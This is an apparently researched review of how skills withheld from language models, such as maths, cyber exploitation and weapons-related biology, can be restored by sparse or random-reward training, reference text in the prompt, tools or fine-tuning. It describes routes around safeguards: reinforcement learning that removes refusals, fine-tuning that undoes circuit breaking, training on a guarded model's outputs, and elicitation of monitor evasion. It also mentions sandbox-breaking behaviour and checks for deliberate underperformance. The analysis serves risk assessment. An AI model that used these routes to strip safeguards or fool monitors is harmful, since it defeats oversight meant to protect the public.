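Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. The gain did not come from mostly rewarding correct answers, because GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and the two should cancel on average.

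Shao and colleagues traced the effect to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. Once a token has become, say, 20 per cent more likely, further rewards stop raising its probability, but penalties still lower it. A token that started at 1 per cent reaches this limit at 1.2 per cent, but one that started at 90 per cent never reaches it, because its limit would be 108 per cent. Random rewards therefore tend to favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, scores no longer improved reliably and could rise or fall by chance.

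One of those likely behaviours was useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, because that model did not already tend to solve problems this way.

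The starting score also depended heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points compared with its default prompt, nearly as much as the coin toss did. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They recommend testing such methods on several model families, because spurious rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models on mathematics. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards improved a Llama model on two logic tasks, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen.

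Qwen may also have already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes an experiment in which models were given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to recall stored answers instead of working them out. The stored answers would still be latent knowledge, but recalling them wouldn't help solve new problems.

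According to the review, the cause is unresolved. Some researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and point to gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly affects how varied the model's answers are.

AIME 2025 avoids some of these problems, because its questions postdate the training data of all the models that Shao and colleagues used. On this exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Training on the sail problem alone, which doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, raised its AIME 2025 score only from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent, a gain of less than one question out of 30. The exam may be too hard for such a small model to show much improvement.

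### Skills whose ingredients are already there

All of these models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before the small training runs began, and Qwen2.5-Math's developers had specialised it in the subject. The experiments therefore show how little training can bring out a skill when the model already has the knowledge it needs, but not how much it would take to restore mathematics to a model trained on text without it. Testing that would require giving the same training to a control model that had never been trained on mathematics.

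Differences between model families also support this, but more weakly than that control would. Llama and OLMo gained less from small or uninformative training runs, and Shao and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining are part of the reason. But these families also differ in design and later training, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the amount of mathematics in their pretraining data.

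Random rewards may help measure what a model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training a model on coin-toss rewards to see how well it can perform without being told which answers are right. In its experiments with OLMo-2, the outcome depended on the starting model and the content of the prompts. A tester could run this alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on a withheld skill. A gain from coin-toss rewards would suggest that at least part of the skill was latent. The lack of a gain would be weaker evidence that the skill was absent, since a latent skill may need accurate rewards to bring it out.

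Withholding a skill by leaving out practice is the easiest method to reverse this way. A model trained on textbooks but not on exercises is in much the same position as Qwen was with mathematics, and a short run of reinforcement learning could supply the missing practice if a program can check the answers. Filtering the training data gives better protection because rewards don't supply facts the model was never trained on. A model could still guess some facts when there are only a few possible answers, but it is very unlikely to guess a long laboratory procedure.

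## Cyber skill in models not trained for it

Anthropic has tried to hold back cyber skills in several of its main products. After the April 2026 experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, it left cyber training out of Claude Opus 5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it also left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the model between the two.

Anthropic seems to have withheld practice at cybersecurity tasks rather than information about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the model and its pre-release tests, lists public web pages among the training data. It mentions filtering but not the removal of text about computer security, so Opus 5 was probably trained on a lot of it. The card states that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, which is slightly weaker than the announcement's wording and leaves open that some ordinary programming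 exercises involved security flaws.

The April experiment is hard to assess because Anthropic has not published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 produced a working attack in 1.2 per cent of attempts on an old version of the Firefox browser, compared with 70.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was weaker in general, so the reduction may explain little of the difference.

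### How much Opus 5 improved

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way to use it. Anthropic ran five cyber tests on Opus 5 with its classifiers switched off. The table shows results from four of them for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which was then Anthropic's strongest model for cyber tasks. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

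| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

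In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then build an exploit for it. The five passing grades range from causing a crash, the lowest, to taking control of the program. In the Firefox test and ExploitBench, which uses part of the Chrome browser, the model is given known flaws and only has to build the exploit. CyScenarioBench simulates whole operations in which each stage depends on earlier ones.

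The two OSS-Fuzz comparisons use different units. The figures 79.4 and 80.0 are percentages of about 830 targets, so the models differed by roughly five targets. The figures 4 and 13 are numbers of targets, or about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent, so even Mythos 5 failed to build a complete exploit for more than 98 per cent of the targets. Luck could explain some of the difference between such small counts. If two equally good models produced 17 complete exploits between them, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5 per cent of the time.

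The Firefox results are stronger evidence of a gap because both models succeeded often. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts and completed the exploit in 60 per cent of those, compared with 225 attempts and 98 per cent for Mythos 5. The similar numbers of attempts with progress suggest that the models are about equally good at the early steps of exploitation. Anthropic interprets them as showing that the models are about equally good at finding vulnerabilities, but they are weaker evidence of that because the test gives the models the crashes to start from.

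Anthropic's documents give conflicting success rates for Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, which makes it unclear how much Opus 5 improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives 61.5 per cent. The Opus 5 card gives 38.5 per cent, which matches the 61.5 per cent failure rate in the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic appears to have swapped successes and failures in some of these documents. The higher success rate is probably correct, because the Claude Sonnet 5 card ranks Opus 4.8 slightly above Sonnet 5, which found a flaw in 54.5 per cent of targets. If so, Opus 5 gained about 18 percentage points over Opus 4.8, not 41.

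### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found a much smaller gap. In an attack on a company network, Opus 5 reached the final goal in 8 of 10 attempts, performing about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

No model has finished a similar simulation that has some basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 also did not finish the third simulation, of an industrial control system. On average it completed more steps there than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, which finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

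The Institute concluded that the three models were similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they had access. This is consistent with the exploit tests, because the simulated networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused login details, which an attacker may be able to use without developing a difficult new exploit. The networks also had no active defenders, and the Institute gave the models a starting point and an objective.

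Opus 5's weakness at exploitation may therefore offer little protection to a poorly defended organisation. Anthropic released Opus 5 with cyber classifiers similar to those on Fable 5 rather than relying on that weakness.

### Why finding and exploiting might differ

Finding a vulnerability is much like ordinary debugging, since both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out how it behaves on unusual input, and testing the idea. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench, which includes software engineering tasks, so an improvement at finding flaws is unsurprising. But ordinary programming rarely involves turning a bug into an attack, so coding practice would help less with exploitation, and a model might need separate practice to become reliable at it.

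The results fit this explanation, but they also show that general ability helps a great deal with exploitation. Complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5 within two months, although Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that exploitation skill will stay low without practice.

Claude Sonnet 5, another model that Anthropic did not deliberately train on cyber tasks, improved less evenly. It found flaws in more OSS-Fuzz targets than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and did slightly better on ExploitBench. But its score fell from 65.2 to 52.7 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. Gains in general ability therefore don't raise every cyber score, even on tests of finding flaws.

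A gap in exploitation could also arise between models with the same amount of practice, because building an exploit takes several steps and small differences in reliability compound. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes it in 60 per cent of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 85 per cent of the time completes it in 20 per cent. The first model would build three times as many exploits as the second, although the two would look nearly equal on a test of the first step.

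ExploitGym, the fifth test in the Opus 5 card, somewhat supports this idea. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task, but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 may have been better at using the extra time to finish difficult exploits. However, Opus 5 did well in the Institute's long network attacks, so it doesn't seem to be generally weak at long tasks.

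### What the comparison can't separate

Anthropic has not published the comparison needed to measure the effect of withholding practice, which would be between Opus 5 and an otherwise identical model with cyber training. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute because the two models may differ in size, design and other training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Anthropic's summary of Mythos 5's training data doesn't mention cyber tasks either, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 had the practice that Opus 5 lacked.

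Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be behind Mythos 5 in biology research too, and doesn't attribute that gap to withheld training, so Mythos 5 may simply be better at difficult technical work. But Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in several other areas, including some coding tests, and Anthropic found the two comparable at AI research. A general difference in strength doesn't easily explain why Opus 5 was so close in those areas and so far behind on Firefox exploits.

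The tests are another source of uncertainty. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* points out that the best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's own evaluation. Anthropic also developed the Firefox test with Mozilla and helped create ExploitGym. Outsiders created ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench, but Anthropic ran all five tests. In ExploitGym, the model under test judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, which could favour a lenient model.

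The near-tie at finding flaws may be partly a ceiling effect. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7 per cent of targets, Opus 5 in 79.4 and Mythos 5 in 80.0. If most of the remaining targets are extremely hard, models of different ability would all score about 80 per cent. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its Opus 5 tests because the best models were already close to the maximum useful score. A harder test might have put Mythos 5 further ahead at finding flaws.

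Refusals could also lower an exploit score, because switching off the classifiers doesn't undo the model's training to decline harmful requests. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no cases of Opus 5 deliberately underperforming, which makes refusals a less likely explanation for a large gap, but the published scores don't separate refusals from failed attempts.

Withheld practice is still a reasonable explanation for part of the exploitation gap, but the evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that leaving out deliberate cyber training did not keep cyber skill low.

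### Later models and another developer

The Opus line continued to improve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, had a success rate of 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench without safeguards. Opus 5's rate was 33.7 per cent, but it faced nine challenges and Opus 5.5 faced ten. If the nine were among the ten, Opus 5.5's rate on them was between 64 and 75 per cent, about twice Opus 5's rate and well above Mythos 5's 47.0 per cent.

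The improvement alone doesn't show whether Anthropic again avoided cyber training. If it did, better general ability alone doubled the score in two months. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from that training. Either way, a weakness in one release of a model line may be gone by the next, even if no outsider tries to restore the skill.

The Mythos line stayed ahead, however. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 known vulnerabilities in a new Anthropic test, while Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. The difference of about 150 vulnerabilities shows that models can still differ noticeably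 at finding flaws. It also fits the idea that OSS-Fuzz made Opus 5 and Mythos 5 look more alike than they were.

OpenAI says that it trained the initial preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.5 for security work, mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. The general model therefore already had most of the skill, and the additional training was closer to removing a refusal than to teaching a skill that OpenAI had withheld.

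### How much practice might close the gap

The cyber section of the Opus 5 card reports no fine-tuning test, so it doesn't show how much training Opus 5 would need to match Mythos 5 at exploitation. There are reasons to think reinforcement learning would work well. A program can check whether an exploit succeeds, as ExploitBench already does. Opus 5 also succeeds in about half of its Firefox attempts and a quarter of its ExploitBench attempts, which is often enough to give the training something to reinforce. On OSS-Fuzz, it completes an exploit for only about 1 target in 200, but rewards for partial progress could help there.

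The number of attempts could still make such training expensive. Wang and colleagues' small mathematics model made most of its gains after about 61,000 answers to a single problem. An ExploitBench attempt can involve 300 turns and last up to 12 hours. At an hour each, 61,000 attempts would take about seven years of running time, although a developer could run many at once. Exploitation might need far fewer attempts, or more, and we can't tell which from experiments on mathematics.

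Anthropic has tried elicitation on a different skill, avoiding detection by a monitor. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on tests of this skill. When Anthropic optimised Mythos 5's prompts or fine-tuned it on successful examples, its performance approached Mythos Preview's without such help. The same approach could help show how much latent skill at exploitation Opus 5 has.

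## Examples, reference text and tools in place of training

People can sometimes restore a withheld skill without training the model. They can paste the missing information into the prompt, show the model worked examples, or connect it to software such as a search engine. These methods often don't require access to the weights, but the effect lasts only while the material stays in the prompt or the tool stays connected.

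A page of text can give a model a missing fact, such as which mutation a laboratory observed in a virus, but it is much less likely to give the model a missing ability, such as writing programs.

### An open-book exam for filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues gave an exam, with and without the source material, to models whose training data had been filtered to remove most text on weapons-related biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the biology the filter targeted. An expert had to be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert had to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book prompt contained only the question and the possible answers, and the open-book prompt also included the abstract.

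The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book exam but almost as well as the unfiltered baseline on the open-book one. Fine-tuning was a much slower way to restore the knowledge. Even the longest run left the filtered models noticeably behind the baseline on a similar test. The comparison overstates the advantage of prompting, though, because an abstract only has to contain the information for one question, while fine-tuning had to cover the whole subject.

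With circuit breaking added, the filtered models did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, because text about the subject disrupted their internal activations. But no model withstood fine-tuning and the open-book prompt together. Fine-tuning on harmless text had been enough to undo circuit breaking in an unfiltered model, so a person with the weights might be able to remove it the same way and then paste the relevant paper into the prompt.

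The exam is better evidence of how well a model reads than of how dangerous it is. If a non-expert can easily answer a question from the abstract, a model that does the same adds very little. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a person who can connect a search tool to a model could also search without the model. This reasoning is sound for questions about single facts but weaker for a task that requires combining fifty papers, where a model could save a non-expert a great deal of work. The exam doesn't cover such tasks.

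It also assumes that someone has already found the right document. In their blog post on the work, O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book version to a search tool that always returns the right text, with nothing misleading or contradictory. Real searches are less reliable. If a task needs ten facts and a search finds each one 90 per cent of the time, it finds all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

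This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. One model would then have two sets of capabilities without a second training run. The company would still need to screen prompts, since other users could paste in any text they had found themselves.

### Why a model can use facts it never learned

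Pretraining gives a model constant practice at using information that it couldn't have stored in advance. When a novel names its detective on one page and mentions her again on the next, the model can predict the name better by copying it from the earlier page. The same is true of a defined term in a contract or a variable in a program. The model therefore learns the general skill of finding and applying information in a passage. Because it learns this from text on every subject, filtering out one subject removes very little of the practice.

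O'Brien and colleagues' general tests support this explanation. In one of them, LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading the whole text. The unfiltered model got 47.1 per cent right and the four filtered versions got between 47.3 and 54.1 per cent, so removing knowledge of a subject by filtering did no visible harm to reading.

The filtered models had also read plenty of ordinary biology, so they knew most of the words in an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues think the small remaining gap on the open-book exam may exist because the baseline combined the abstract with knowledge in its parameters. A model pretrained with token removal, which has never read the words of the withheld subject, might find such an abstract harder to use.

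Examples of questions and answers helped the filtered models less than the abstracts did. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 questions and their answers in the prompt before asking a different question. The filtered models still did worse than the baseline, especially when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. The examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they contain few of the facts needed for the next question. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering against this attack, and combining the two made the models robust to it.

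### Translating from one grammar book

Kalamang is a useful test of how much a model can learn from a prompt because the web contains almost nothing in the language. In Tanzer and colleagues' benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book and a small set of other materials. *Cartridges* (2025) reports that these include 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. Because the book is long, the benchmark also provides extracts from it. One, of about 50,000 tokens, contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the complete word list. Another, of about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues considered most important for translation.

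A model that can already translate between other languages has much of the ability it needs to translate Kalamang, and the book supplies the vocabulary and rules it lacks. If a model could learn the language by reading the rules, a textbook might similarly restore a skill that a developer had filtered out.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) examined which part of the book enabled the translations. It found no evidence that models could make effective use of the grammatical explanations to translate Kalamang, Nepali or Guarani. The models relied on the book's example translations. The explanations gave no significant further advantage once the analysis accounted for the additional words they contained. Translated sentences also improved the results more per token than the whole book did.

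Grammatical information did help the models judge whether a sentence was grammatical and label the parts of each word with their meaning and function. They therefore seem to have understood the stated rules but struggled to apply them when translating. The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at this.

The result suggests that a manual's worked examples could matter more than its theory for restoring a withheld skill. A developer who filters out textbooks but leaves in collections of solved problems may have removed the less useful material. The study also found that small translation models fine-tuned for the task matched large models given the book in their prompts. Reference text can replace training, but it isn't necessarily cheaper or better when suitable training data exists.

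### Programming examples for models trained on old text

Programming is a harder test because a model trained only on old books has seen no computer code. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a series of models on English text published before 1931. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. They compared these with modern models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code. Both groups were tested on HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python programs. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples.

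The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, even though a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. Under this generous standard, a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting credit for it.

Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues see this as a hint that the model understood inverse functions. This is possible, but the model had 100 attempts, and copying the example with small random changes would also occasionally produce the decoder.

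Examples in the prompt helped a model much more when it already had the skill. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one solved problem in the prompt improved the larger Qwen mathematics model almost as much as training did. The contrast involves different subjects and models, so it isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that a few examples mostly elicit skills and teach very little.

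Lack of code may not be the only reason the models did badly, because the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many errors with old books. For the same compute, models trained on text from conventional scanning software performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. The models trained on old text therefore had a general handicap, although they came close to their modern counterparts on basic language understanding and numeracy.

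In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that talkie, the largest model, got 35.6 per cent right on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters, got 28.2 per cent, and Qwen3-4B, from 2025, got 51.6. Talkie is weak by current standards, and a stronger model without any knowledge of computers might learn more from the same examples. Levine and colleagues report that programming scores improve slowly but steadily as their models grow. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Testing a model of that ability would be more informative.

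These models may not completely lack modern knowledge, because an old book can have a modern introduction and a catalogue can give a modern document the wrong date. A version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues had to remove web addresses and fragments of web page code while building their own collection of pre-1914 text. If similar text remained in talkie's data, its programming scores would overstate what a model can learn from examples alone. But the scores were very low, so leakage doesn't weaken the conclusion that a handful of examples fell far short of teaching programming.

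The leaks also seem small compared with the knowledge the models lack. Luo and colleagues measured how well several models predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on old text were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while a modern Llama model did about equally well across the period.

### Tools measured in training compute

Tools and other software around a model can improve its results in many ways, which makes their effects hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

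compute-equivalent gain = C₀(S) ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, S is its score with the tool, and C₀(S) is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool.

To take an invented example, suppose that a model trained with 10²² operations scores 40 per cent on a test, and one trained with 10²³ scores 50. A search tool raises the smaller model's score to 47. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 47 is seven tenths of the way from 40 to 50, so:

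C₀(47) = 10²²·⁷ ≈ 5 × 10²²

compute-equivalent gain = (5 × 10²²) ÷ 10²² = 5

The tool improves performance on this test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. If training the model cost $10 million, training one to do as well without the tool would cost about $50 million.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. They found that most of these techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use such a technique typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, or under $100,000 for the model they used as an example. These figures come from published results, not new experiments, and describe the systems of 2023. Some of the techniques, such as fine-tuning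 a model to use a web browser, change the model's parameters, so the figures include gains that require training.

The gain depends heavily on how quickly scores rise with compute. If ten times the compute added 5 points instead of 10, the same 7-point improvement from the tool would correspond to a gain of about 25 (10¹·⁴) instead of about 5 (10⁰·⁷).

Measuring a gain by the extra training compute needed to match it causes trouble with filtered models. A filtered model's score on the forget domain may stay near chance however much compute its developer adds, because the training data lacks the necessary text. If an abstract in the prompt then raises the score to 80 per cent, no amount of extra training on the filtered data would match it, so the gain has no finite value. Comparing with unfiltered models gives a finite value, but it measures how much compute is needed to reach that score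 when training on unfiltered data.

A tool's gain can be set against the compute slowdown caused by filtering only if both figures come from the same test and the tool helps a filtered model as much as an ordinary one. Otherwise, a slowdown of 30 and a gain of 20 don't imply that the model is only 1.5 times behind. A calculator might give a gain of 20 in arithmetic but no help in virology, while a search engine that finds the missing paper could close the whole gap.

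Tools can make up for missing abilities as well as missing facts. For example, if software ran the Python code written by Shao and colleagues' Qwen model, the model would not have to predict the output. It would still have to write a correct program, so the tool would replace only part of the skill.

### What a prompt can't supply

Giving a model reference text can help a tester work out what the model lacks. If its performance recovers, it was probably missing facts. If not, it may be unable to apply those facts, or it may have a safeguard that interferes with reading about the subject, as the circuit-broken models did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can help distinguish these two cases because it tends to remove such safeguards.

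The material can also be too long to fit in a prompt. Every model has a *context window*, the most text it can process at once. The 50,000-token extract on Kalamang was too long for the model in *SIEVE* (2026), so *SIEVE* had to extend the context window before testing the model with the extract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers for fine-tuning, which came to about 150 million tokens. A prompt of a million tokens would hold about 160 of those papers, less than 1 per cent. A search tool avoids this limit for someone who knows what to look for, but a person new to the subject may not recognise which papers matter.

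Reusing a long prompt many times can take more compute than fine-tuning on the same text. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, compared with about six for training on it. If the software doesn't save its intermediate results, the model has to process a whole book again for each question, so three questions take about as much compute as training on the book once. Even if the model needed a hundred training passes to learn the book, fine-tuning would use less compute after about 300 questions.

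Some skills depend more on practice than on information. If Claude Opus 5 is weak at building exploits partly because it lacks practice, adding a manual to the prompt wouldn't fix that, because its training data probably included similar manuals. Repeated attempts with a program that checks the results would help more, because the model can retry steps that fail.

Other skills rest on judgement that nobody has written down, such as an experienced technician's sense that a cell culture is going wrong. A user can't put this knowledge in a prompt, and an unfiltered model couldn't have learned it from text either. Its absence is an obstacle to anyone who relies on a language model in the laboratory, but it isn't a result of the developer's filtering. If models began to learn such judgement from practice with real feedback, a developer could withhold it by leaving that practice out of training.

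## Who can close a gap, what it costs and what the delay is worth

Restoring a withheld skill by training requires access to the weights, data on the subject, the expertise to run the training, a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and compute. People differ in which of these they lack, so one person may easily close a gap that another cannot. The table assumes that the skill is missing from the model and not just hidden by refusal training.

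| Who | Weights | Subject data | Expertise and checking | Compute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has them | Has the text it removed | Has the staff | Has plenty | Its own policy |
| Someone with open weights | Downloads them | Has to collect it | Has to have or hire it | Often under $100 for small models | Data and expertise |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | The company keeps them | Has to get it past the company's checks | Needs some | Pays the company | The company's checks |
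| A user with prompts only | The company keeps them | Has to find the right document | Has to judge the answers | Needs almost none | Finding the document and getting it past any classifier |
| A rival that trains its own model | Makes its own | Collects ordinary text without filtering it | Needs a research team | Up to many millions of dollars | Compute and staff |

### What stops each of them

The developer could restore the skill at any time. It may also restore part of the skill unintentionally, because a more capable successor can pick up a skill that nobody deliberately taught it, as Claude Opus 5 did with cybersecurity.

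For someone who downloads an open-weight model, compute is often the smallest problem. The Deep Ignorance study reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 8.5 chip-hours per run. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to 10 chip-hours at $5 each, which gives their $50 estimate for the Deep Ignorance models. The estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is available, and they acknowledge that some people currently can't fine-tune a language model at all.

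Preparing the data can cost more than the training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 papers. At one minute per paper, an expert earning $50 an hour would take about 400 hours to check them all, which would cost about $20,000, or 400 times as much as the compute. Someone could spend less by automating the work or accepting worse data, but the estimate suggests that most of the effort would go into preparing the data.

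Exploits are easy to check because a program can grade them, but a novice without a specialist or a laboratory can't tell whether a repaired biology model's answers are right.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights and runs the training, so it can inspect the data and test the new model before the customer uses it. Even so, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that used fine-tuning access to remove a frontier model's safeguards. The company's checks are weakest when the skill is only hidden, because harmless examples from a related subject might bring it out, as they did in password-locked models. If the company filtered the subject out of pretraining, the customer has to submit text about that subject, which the company can notice much more easily. Data filtering should therefore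 protect a fine-tuning service better than it protects an open-weight model.

A user who can only prompt the model can paste in missing facts but can't give it practice. A company may also notice hundreds of attempts at one task.

A rival can train its own model instead of repairing someone else's. Pretraining an unfiltered model of the same size and training length as those in Deep Ignorance would take about 2.3 × 10²² operations. At the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume for H100 chips, that would cost about $75,000, or 1,500 times as much as one fine-tuning run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $16 million at the same rate. Neither figure includes salaries or failed runs. A rival can also use a guarded model's outputs to help train another model. In tests by Kaunismaa and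 colleagues, fine-tuning an open model on permitted answers closed about 40 per cent of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model.

### A well-funded attempt on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a capable attacker could do with it. They did not release the resulting models.

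The experimenters imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, data on the dangerous subject and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build a similar model from scratch. The experimenters used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which most attackers would not have.

Removing the model's refusals took only a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and its general abilities stayed intact.

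For biology, they also trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the experimenters had made training data for that skill.

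The fine-tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The attempt achieved very little in cybersecurity. The experimenters trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, then tested it on harder ones set for professionals. Its score rose by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. On simulated networks, where the task was to carry out a whole attack, neither the model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints, so this test was too hard to show any difference between them.

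One reason for the contrast is that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't improve its results there. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of cases, and found something useful in only 4 per cent.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. They had little to do with security knowledge. The model had already trained extensively on long tasks, so a few hundred puzzles added little. Copying successful solutions from a stronger model and choosing among several possible next steps also raised scores by at most four percentage points.

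Another way to close the gap was to let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's live network would probably attract attention.

Even a large budget can therefore fail to give a model a skill if the model's general ability is too low. Wallace and colleagues were trying to match o3, which was better at many of the tasks. Closing the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline is a different problem.

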